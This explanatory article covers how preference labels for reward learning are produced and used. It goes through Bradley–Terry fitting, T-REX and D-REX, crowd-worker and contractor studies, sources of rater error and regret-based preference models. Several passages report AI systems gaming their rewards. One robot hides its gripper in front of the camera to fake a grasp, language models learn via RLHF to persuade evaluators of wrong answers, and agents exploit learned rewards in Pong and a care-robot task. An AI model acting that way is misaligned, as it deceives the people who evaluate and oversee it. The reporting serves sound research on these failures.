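# Where preference labels for reward learning come from: untrained raters, robot-chosen queries and noise-injected imitation policies

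## What is a preference label, and how does it become a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that follows each action, and normally a programmer writes the function that computes it. Preference-based reinforcement learning starts without that function. A person or a program compares two stretches of behaviour and records which is better, and this record is called a preference label. An algorithm works out a reward function from many labels, and the agent then trains on it. Labels can come from people who know nothing about the task, from answers to questions that a robot picks, or from a program that adds random actions to a copied behaviour and labels the versions with less noise as better.

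A robot arm has to carry a full cup from a table to a shelf. At each moment the arm is in a state (the angles of its joints, the position of the cup) and takes an action (a command to its motors). Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. One attempt at the task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a short piece of a trajectory is a clip. A reward function gives each step a number, perhaps a small positive one for moving towards the shelf and a large negative one for spilling. The return of a trajectory or clip is the sum of those numbers. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the sums below leave out.

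### Why compare at all?

Writing the reward function for the cup is harder than it looks, because one has to settle every trade-off in advance, in numbers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a small driving example. A safe drive returns 10, a car that stays parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car. Hardly anyone would want that ranking, but −50 does not look like a mistake when one writes it down, and reversing the ranking takes a crash penalty of more than 90.

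Specialists mostly get there by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the teams behind eight self-driving papers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Language models now do much of this work by writing reward functions as code, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. The same study found policies that scored well by behaving badly. One simulated care robot, whose task was to scratch a patient's itch, earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward and at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. (Force hardly shows on video, so a person comparing clips might have missed it too.)

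People can also demonstrate the task or grade the robot's attempts, but both are awkward. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that few people can demonstrate a motion on an arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and that scoring someone else's attempt is also hard. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab asks the reader to imagine watching a robot grasp an object and then rating the grasp from 0 to 10. Saying which of two grasps was better is easier. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the rater to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete's performance but can still give useful feedback.

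Some evidence suggests that the advantage of comparisons over scores is partly statistical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. But comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots when a program replaced the people and supplied exact scores or comparisons from the true reward built into the benchmark. This was probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

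A comparison combines several judgements into one label. If one clip is faster and the other safer, "better" has no clear answer, and two clips from different stages of a task may not be comparable. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let raters name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and give a preference label for each. Across six manipulation tasks, this beat methods that used only single overall labels or success signals by 38 percentage points.

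### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between labels and rewards is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each step of a clip a number. Write R(A) for the sum over clip A and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

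Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, returns of 2 and 1 give the same probability as returns of 12 and 11. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step therefore fits labels on clips of equal length just as well, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on them.

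Fitting the reward model means making the observed labels probable. Let μ be 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and 0.5 for a tie; pairs that the rater cannot compare drop out of the data. The cross-entropy loss for one label is

loss = −μ ln P(A over B) − (1 − μ) ln P(B over A),

and training adjusts the network to reduce the total over all labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It remains the standard form: *PrefMoE* (2026), a recent method for coping with unreliable labels, starts from the same probability and the same loss.

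Suppose the reward model currently predicts a return of 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. Then P(A over B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is P − μ, and with respect to R(B) it is the same amount with the opposite sign. If training could move the two returns directly, one step of size 1 down that slope would have these effects:

| Label | Loss before the step | New R(A) | New R(B) | New P(A over B) |
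|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | 2.27 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 1.77 | 1.23 | 0.63 |
| B is better | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.39 |

A label that agrees with the prediction widens the gap between the returns a little, while one that disagrees moves them 2.7 times as far, enough in this example to reverse their order. The more confident the wrong prediction, the further the returns move.

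In practice the step changes the network's weights, so the rewards of similar states in other clips change too. The label doesn't identify which moment decided the preference, so every step of the winning clip gets the same push upwards. If the arm spilled less in clip A but also happened to pass to the left of a lamp, both facts get credit. A reward model needs many labels partly because the credit for passing left of the lamp can be cancelled only by other pairs, in which the losing clip does so as often as the winning one.

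Another flaw in the formula is that the chance of choosing the worse clip approaches zero as the gap in return grows, whereas a tired person can press the wrong key even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a tenth of answers are random. This changes 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the loss from any single label to about 3, however strongly the label disagrees with the prediction.

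### Each label as a cut

A label can also be understood geometrically, most clearly when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the trajectory. For a car, these might be its speed, its alignment with the lane and its distance from the nearest other car. Let φ(A) be the list of feature values of trajectory A, and w the list of weights. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) explain that a person who prefers A to B reveals that w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. This inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary through the origin and rules out the half that disagrees with the label.

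With two features, the weights can be narrowed down by hand. If trajectory A scores 0.8 for speed and 0.3 for clearance from other cars, and trajectory B scores 0.5 and 0.7, a person who prefers B rules out every weighting in which clearance counts for less than three quarters as much as speed. A second pair with different values rules out the weights on one side of a different line, leaving a wedge. More comparisons can narrow the wedge but never reduce it to a point, because only the direction of w affects the ordering, and doubling all the weights leaves that direction unchanged.

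*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) random cuts to the wedge are enough to remove x per cent of the ambiguity, so seven labels would remove 99 per cent. Nobody gets this rate in practice, because drawing such cuts at random would require knowing the true reward, and a pair on which all the surviving weights already agree removes nothing. The paper also proves that a full ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, since the ranking includes the cuts between the best policy and each rival and adds the cuts among the rivals.

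The same picture applies to neural networks, except that the boundaries are curved instead of flat. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the learner treats labels as hard cuts, one false label permanently rules out the true reward. Bıyık and Sadigh instead use a probabilistic model, whose logistic curve makes the weights on the wrong side of a label less likely without excluding them, so later labels can make them likely again.

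### How T-REX gets thousands of labels from one ranking

Judging clips one pair at a time is slow. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced an alternative called T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), in which a program generates the labels from a ranking of a handful of whole trajectories. Twelve ranked trajectories contain 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes video-game screens as input. So the program repeatedly draws two trajectories, cuts a random clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one. The network is then trained on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss above.

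For tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the researchers drew 5,000 pairs of clips, each 50 steps long, from trajectories of 1,000 steps. For most Atari games, they drew 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, from twelve playthroughs. Twelve playthroughs form only 66 pairs, so the 6,000 labels contain no more judgement, human or otherwise, than those 66 comparisons. The ranking came from the true reward in the main experiments and from crowd workers in a further one.

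Some labels will be wrong because a clip inherits the rank of its whole trajectory. Suppose the robot arm fumbles the grasp but delivers the cup in one attempt, and grasps it cleanly but drops it in another. The first attempt ranks higher, so a clip of the fumble is labelled better than a clip of the clean grasp. Training can still work despite many such errors, as long as better trajectories contain more good clips overall. For Atari, the researchers added a rule that the clip from the better trajectory must not start earlier than the clip from the worse one. This prevents comparisons between the opening of a good game and the late stages of a poor one, and it favours reward models whose output rises as the game progresses. The rule would not help with the cup example, because both clips come from the same stage.

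When the researchers used short clips from Enduro, a racing game, the trained agent scored no points. When they switched to 2,000 pairs of nearly complete trajectories, keeping only every third to sixth frame, the agent scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration. With nobody supervising the agent while it trained, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored nothing in the eighth, Hero.

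### Behavioural cloning

Replacing the person who ranks also requires behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from a demonstrator's example trajectories. The demonstrator can be a person or a program. Each state in the trajectories is an input, and the demonstrator's action in that state is the correct answer. Training picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, called the cloned policy. It uses no rewards or comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite a quadrotor that learned to follow forest trails from images recorded by a hiker's cameras, with the hiker's walking direction as the correct answer.

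When a cloned policy makes a small error, the robot enters a state that the demonstrator never visited. The policy has no examples to follow there, so it errs again and the errors compound. Cloning also doesn't normally produce a policy better than the demonstrator. D-REX, which Brown and colleagues built on T-REX, uses the cloned policy to generate trajectories it can rank. It adds random actions to the policy in increasing amounts and ranks trajectories with less noise higher.

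### Which pair, which judge, and when

Behind every label lie three decisions: which two behaviours to compare, who or what judges them, and when to collect the answer.

| Source of labels | Which pair | Judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained raters, as in Christiano and colleagues | Clips of the agent's own behaviour | A person with brief instructions | Throughout the agent's training |
| Robot-chosen queries, as in Sadigh and colleagues | A pair that the robot composes so that either answer cuts away a large part of the weight space | A person | In sequence, each query depending on earlier answers |
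| Noise-ranked labels, as in Brown and colleagues | Trajectories from a cloned policy at two noise levels | No one; the lower noise level counts as better | In one batch, before the agent trains |

A label can come from both an untrained rater and a robot-chosen query, because the first term describes who judges and the second describes how the pair was chosen. Christiano and colleagues did something similar when they fitted several reward models and sent their contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. The choice of judge has the widest consequences because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, it determines which distinctions the reward model can learn at all.

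The timing of labels matters because an agent in training moves on to behaviour that nobody has compared yet. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, the reward model captured part of the true reward and the agent exploited what it missed. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. T-REX also fixes its labels before the agent trains, and on Pong its reward model gave higher reward to long games that neither side clearly won. T-REX still beat its demonstrations on seven games, so early labels can be enough. Noise-ranked labels carry the same risk because they are also all produced before the agent trains.

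## Can people with no training teach a task by comparing clips?

People with no training can teach many simulated tasks by comparing clips. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm, and on most tasks their labels trained agents almost as well as labels computed from the true reward. Crowd workers have since labelled dozens of datasets, with broadly similar results. The clearest failures seem to occur when clips are too short to understand or when videos are so long that raters lose count of what happens in them.

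### Contractors against a synthetic oracle

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds and the average answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The instructions told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. In Hopper, the better clip was the one where the centre of a one-legged robot moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. In Pong, the ball should get past the opponent's paddle and not past the player's own. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips of an unfamiliar game can be confusing.

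The researchers compared the human raters with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers every query by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so it makes no labeling errors. They also trained agents directly on the true reward, without labels.

On eight simulated robot tasks, people answered 700 queries per task and the oracle answered 350, 700 or 1,400. Agents trained on 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The 700 human labels were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 oracle labels. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and the results were often similar to those from 3,300 oracle labels. The researchers suspected that human labels did worse because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered too narrow a range of behaviour.

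These figures are uncertain because every human curve comes from a single training run, while the oracle curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so a gap on any one task could be due to chance. Contractors labelled six of the eight robot tasks. Because time was short, one of the authors labelled the other two, Reacher (a robot arm that has to point at a target) and Cheetah (a running robot).

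The study is best known for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had a reward function for. The researchers supplied the 900 preference labels themselves, in under an hour. They also taught Cheetah to move forward on one leg, and a car in Enduro to keep level with the traffic. These three results show that comparisons can teach new behaviour, but not whether an untrained person could teach it.

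### Where people did better or worse than the oracle

In the Ant task, a four-legged robot has to run to the right. The contractors' labels did significantly better than the oracle's on this task, apparently because the instructions put standing upright first and speed second. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Much of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, and an oracle that followed the same rule might have done just as well.

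In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent that starts with random actions hardly ever does. The true reward is therefore probably zero for both clips in most early comparisons, and the oracle calls them a tie. A person can see that one car is catching up with the car ahead while the other is drifting, and will prefer the first. Christiano and colleagues found that their contractors tended to reward any such progress. The resulting agent outperformed one trained on the true reward with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and did about as well as one trained with DQN, another standard algorithm.

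In Q\*bert, by contrast, human labels worked worse than oracle labels. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. With oracle labels, the agent learned slowly but eventually came close to agents trained on the true reward, while with human labels it never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. That seems plausible, because the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds and the value of a hop depends on which cubes still need changing and where the enemies are heading.

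### Mechanical Turk workers and whole games

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with human judgement by showing people videos of whole demonstrations instead of short clips. For each of eight Atari games, they used the same twelve playthroughs by partly trained agents as in their main experiments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a brief description of the game's goal, watched two playthroughs side by side and chose the better one or "Not Sure".

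The researchers collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped pairs where the vote tied or "Not Sure" won, leaving 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. T-REX then cut the playthroughs into clips and trained a reward model as before. In the table, a label is correct if it agrees with the true scores of the two playthroughs. The last column gives the result when the ranking came from the true scores.

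| Game | Correct labels | Accuracy | Best demonstration | Agent trained on workers' labels | Agent trained on true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 of 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Space Invaders | 50 of 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
| Seaquest | 45 of 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Pong | 43 of 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Hero | 45 of 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
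| Q\*bert | 44 of 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Beam Rider | 34 of 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Enduro | 34 of 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |

The paper's main text reports accuracy of 63 to 88 per cent, but that range leaves out Enduro. The workers got 34 of the 58 Enduro pairs right, not much better than the 29 or so expected from guessing.

The agents beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but label accuracy did not reliably predict which five. Beam Rider and Enduro had the same number of correct labels, and Enduro had only four more wrong ones, but the Beam Rider agent scored 2.6 times as much as the best demonstration and the Enduro agent scored almost nothing. The Hero agent failed with far better labels than Beam Rider's. It also failed with the true ranking, so better raters would not have helped. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the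 complexity of the game, which combines a maze with several objectives. In Pong, the workers were right four times out of five, but the agent scored below the best demonstration. Pong and Enduro were the only games in which the agent beat the best demonstration with the true ranking but not with the workers' labels.

One likely reason is that the accuracy figure gives every mistake equal weight. Confusing two games with nearly the same score does little harm, but placing the worst game above the best can badly distort the reward model. In a separate test on Hopper, the researchers introduced errors by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the ranking, and T-REX still worked with up to about 15 per cent of pairs wrong. The good result on Beam Rider, where 37 per cent were wrong, is less surprising if most of those pairs involved games of similar quality, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show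 whether they did.

Each agent's score is the best of three training runs, so it is somewhat higher than a typical run would give. The label accuracy may be lower than other raters would achieve. The researchers regarded it as a worst case because the workers had not played the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random.

The two studies had opposite results on Enduro and Q\*bert. Contractors taught Enduro successfully from clips of under two seconds, which show whether a car is gaining on its rivals, whereas Mechanical Turk workers probably had to count the cars gained and lost over a whole race. The contractors failed to teach Q\*bert, but workers who saw whole playthroughs were right three times out of four, and the agent scored 66,082. A high score in Q\*bert doesn't prove that the labels conveyed what good play is, though. With the true ranking, the agent got its points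 from a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, and the reward model for that run predicted the scores of other games badly.

### A hundred workers and thirty datasets

The largest test of crowd labels for control tasks came five years later. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) employed about 100 people aged 18 to 45 from a wide range of occupations, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics. The project covers 30 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand, Atari games and simulated driving. For most tasks, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips. The clips of walking robots lasted four seconds.

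The agents in these experiments learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without practising in the simulator. This is called offline reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the labels gave every recorded step a reward, and the algorithm then trained the best policy it could from those recordings. The table compares three sources of reward, using the learning algorithm that did best overall and the simplest reward model. For the first three rows, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is the score of an expert policy.

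| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Synthetic-oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand with pen, door or hammer (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated driving (3 scenarios), success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Crowd labels did slightly worse than oracle labels on the robot tasks and better on the driving tasks. Where they did worse, the choice of network trained on the labels often mattered more than where the labels came from. Switching to a transformer, a more elaborate network that processes the clip as a sequence, narrowed the gap on the robot hand from four points to about one. But on one Hopper dataset, the same switch cut the score from 87 to 23 with the same crowd labels.

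Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on five Atari games. Average scores were higher with crowd labels than with oracle labels in all five, although in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. In Breakout the agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with oracle labels, and in Q\*bert they scored 11,302 with crowd labels and 8,171 with oracle labels. So untrained raters can teach Q\*bert, but these workers had played the game for at least ten minutes, and the agent could draw on recordings of a partly trained player, while the agent in the 2017 study had to learn from scratch.

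The driving results are the most striking because the hand-written reward was a strong baseline. It combined eight terms, including a penalty of 40 for a collision and 0.3 for every time step, and the researchers had revised it several times. On a left turn across a junction, agents trained on it succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for agents trained on crowd labels. In one case, the agent trained on the hand-written reward ran into a car waiting ahead, while the agent trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. On a straight road, however, the hand-written reward did better, with a success rate of 71 per cent against 62. A fifth of the recorded drives also came from an agent that succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, so there was plenty of good driving to learn from.

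These workers had no background in the subject, but they were given rules. For a walking robot, one rule was that a robot about to fall lost the comparison even if it had travelled further. For driving, a list of priorities put reaching the endpoint and avoiding collisions above speed. Specialists wrote the lists and supplied five worked examples for each task. The experiment therefore tested whether people can apply a written standard, and gives little evidence about whether they would have arrived at it themselves. Still, such a list is much easier to write than a reward function, because it ranks the criteria without putting numbers on them.

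A list does not remove every conflict between criteria. In a crowdsourced pool of 2,000 pairs for Hopper, *PrefMoE* found signs of two competing preferences. A reward model with two specialised parts did better than one with a single part, and one part seemed to reward a stable gait while the other rewarded forward progress. A single reward model is a compromise between raters who care more about not falling and those who care more about distance.

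In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), Torne, Balsells and colleagues used an even simpler comparison, asking 109 non-experts in 13 countries which of two states in a simulated kitchen task was closer to the goal. The recommended batch of 30 answers took under two minutes on average. The agent learned better from the resulting 2,678 labels than from synthetic ones, perhaps because the reward function behind the synthetic labels was crude. The researchers used the labels only to guide where the agent explored next, not as a reward, and the policy learned from the routes the agent had found. A wrong answer therefore wasted some time but could not teach the agent a wrong goal, so this method tolerates untrained raters' mistakes better than reward learning does.

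Small groups of raters remain common. For *PAWS* (2026), a method for learning from preferences, ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two simulated robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. These 500 labels per task were enough to train policies, and on the door task PAWS outperformed nearly all the methods it was compared with.

"Human labels" in this literature can also come from specialists. Kim and colleagues and An and colleagues each published datasets in 2023 that other researchers have reused. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that most of these datasets contain only 100 pairs and that domain experts labelled them following specific criteria, so good results on them are not evidence about untrained people.

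### Untrained raters beside experts

Yuan and colleagues tested crowd workers on the left-turn driving task by comparing their labels with those of experts, rather than with a benchmark's true reward. The researchers served as the experts and labelled 300 clips themselves, then had crowd workers label samples of 100 under three conditions. Some workers saw only the task description, others also saw the worked examples, and in the third condition the researchers also filtered the labels. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98 per cent. Some of this agreement comes from selection, because the filter discards work that disagrees too often with a small set of expert answers. The experts had also written the rules that the workers applied, and those rules leave little room for disagreement.

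Untrained raters have also scored surgery, where nobody can reduce the judgement to a short list of criteria. The videos show human surgeons, and the raters give scores instead of comparing pairs, so the results apply only loosely to robots. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, two specialists and more than 30 untrained people scored each of 64 clips from eight operations to remove the oesophagus. The researchers had predicted how the scores would relate to the team's experience, blood loss, operating time and a more detailed expert assessment. Fewer than three quarters of the predictions held for either group's scores, so an expert's score on a general scale was apparently not a reliable standard for judging the crowd's.

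In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, the two surgeons who rated simulated prostate operations agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One tended to score several points lower than the other. The researchers also did not know whether the crowd workers had understood the categories they were scoring. Untrained raters can match experts overall while responding to something other than what they were asked to score, such as how quickly the instruments move.

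Experts can agree closely on how well a robot arm performs a task. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), a panel graded robots on manipulation tasks, and each expert's ranking correlated at 0.91 with the rest of the panel's (1 would mean an identical order). A record of success or failure correlated with the experts' grades at only 0.53. Untrained raters who noticed only whether the robot succeeded would therefore miss much of what experts see.

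### What untrained people judge well

People with brief instructions judge most reliably when the clip shows the deciding event and one criterion clearly comes first. They need no expertise to see whether a robot is upright, a car has been overtaken or a door is further open. They are less reliable when both attempts succeed or both fail, and even less so when they have to infer something the video doesn't show.

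Agreement between raters, whatever their background, is indirect evidence that untrained people can teach a task by comparing clips. If people who watch the same two videos disagree, either someone made a mistake or there is no single right answer. *R2S-Eval* (2026) had three annotators compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three agreed on 78.5 per cent of the pairs in one setting and 80 per cent in the other. A third of the pairs compared a success with a failure, which should be easy to judge, but even if the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they must also have been unanimous on about two thirds of the rest. *BOT-Scale* (2026) had eight annotators score 800 videos from 1 to 5, and the scores of single raters correlated at 0.82. Some of that agreement probably also reflects the difference between success and failure, since 37 per cent of the videos showed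 failures.

Finer distinctions are harder to judge. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six raters compared two policies that pushed objects or poured from containers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.45 for pushing and 0.37 for pouring. Although they disagreed about many individual pairs, all six preferred the same policy in a majority of scenes.

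Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected 8,749 comparisons of simulated robot-arm videos from Mechanical Turk workers, whom they describe as everyday end-users. Workers first had to get at least eight of ten easy pairs right, and then had to describe each robot's attempt in writing before choosing. They ranked six policies in the same order as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored the robots' progress from video and simulator data. Six policies make 15 match-ups, so each had nearly 600 votes on average, enough to outweigh many careless ones. Training a reward model is harder, because the model must learn which behaviour is better within a task, not just which of six policies wins more often.

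In *RIFT* (2026), raters agreed less when the answer was not directly visible. AI coding agents rebuilt photographed scenes as interactive simulations, and five raters compared the results in pairs. Two raters gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time when asked which scene looked like the better reconstruction, but only 48 per cent of the time when asked which was more ready for a robot to manipulate, even though the material included images of a simulated robot trying. Guessing among the three possible answers would produce agreement about a third of the time.

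Raters cannot judge some qualities, such as force, from a clip. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the researchers removed that penalty before their experiments. This made the comparison between humans and the oracle fair, but it also meant that the tasks scored only what a rater could see. On a real arm, where torque matters, the comparison would have been less favourable to the human raters.

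Raters can also notice something that the true reward leaves out. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots after a short practice round, with each clip's true return shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return because the other robot looked clumsy or took a roundabout path. A benchmark would count those answers as errors, but they may well be the better labels if the aim is a robot that people want to have around.

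## Why do raters make mistakes, and what reduces them?

Some mistakes are accidents, such as when a rater presses the wrong key or guesses because two clips look alike. Other raters are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same pair, so collecting more answers cancels out most of these errors. More answers don't fix mistakes whose cause all raters share. If the video doesn't show the robot's fingers, everyone who watches it misses the same thing, and extra answers only make the wrong label look more certain.

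Voting, weighting and filtering mainly reduce accidental errors. Correcting a mistake that raters share requires changing what they see, which question they answer, or how the algorithm interprets their answers.

| Cause | Example | Do more raters help? | What else helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired rater presses the wrong key | Yes | Assuming some random answers; filtering |
| Pair too close to call | Two robots finish a centimetre apart | Yes, but little is at stake | An "equal" option |
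| Clip without context | A single hop in Q\*bert | Only if most raters can work out the context | Longer clips; a "cannot compare" option |
| Fact the video doesn't show | Force at the robot's joints | No | Another view; a penalty that a program calculates |
| Different standard | The rater judges decisions, the algorithm expects total reward | No | A different preference model; training the raters |

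Mistakes on pairs of clips with similar returns do the least harm, because the Bradley–Terry model already accounts for disagreement about them. If two returns differ by 0.1, the model predicts that about 48 per cent of answers will favour the worse clip.

How much context raters lack depends partly on the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this held. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Missing context can also lead all raters to make the same mistake. For example, a reversing car looks worse than one driving forwards unless raters know that the reversing car is parking.

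### What the video hides

Raters cannot see the torques at a robot's joints. In their experiments with simulated robots, Brown and colleagues therefore trained agents on the learned reward plus the benchmark's usual penalty for large torques, which a program can calculate without a rater. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the agents still needed the ranking to learn the task.

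A blind spot that hardly matters in the first clips can matter more as training continues, because the agent tries many behaviours and keeps whatever earns more reward. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Even careful raters could have been fooled, because a grasp and a near miss look the same from that angle. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

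People who rate language models face a similar problem with text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined models that answered questions and wrote programs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) When the training reward was an imperfect substitute for correctness, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the reward was given only for correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, which led evaluators to choose "unsure". Raters can therefore fail to recognize good work as well as approve bad work.

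### Total reward or good decisions?

The Bradley–Terry loss used so far assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and argue that people judge by something else. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid loses 1 point with every move until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two moves towards the goal and the other two moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would surely choose the one where the agent moves towards the goal.

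Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V(s) be the highest return an agent could still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

Suppose both clips start five moves from the goal, so V(start) is −5. The first clip makes two moves towards the goal, leaving three to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second makes two moves away, leaving seven to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the logistic formula uses regret, with lower regret counting as better, the rater has a 98 per cent chance of picking the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair, with equal partial returns of −2 and a regret of 4 for the worse clip.

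In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall. If the clip ends before the crash, its partial return is higher than that of a clip in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. When luck affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decisions rather than their results, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor choice even in a clip where the ticket wins.

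To find out which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10 × 10 grid. The workers learned what each event was worth in dollars, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.62 with partial return and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The partial return model typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 54 per cent, and the regret model about 57 per cent. Regret fits better but leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

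The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model when trained on small sets of labels. With large sets, both models always did, although the regret model usually scored a little higher. The partial-return model had help from a second batch of labels, which the researchers collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

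Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change how well partial return fits the labels, but it matters in tasks that end when the agent succeeds. If every move earns +1 instead of −1, the fit is just as good, but the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Under regret, the two reward functions fit the labels differently.

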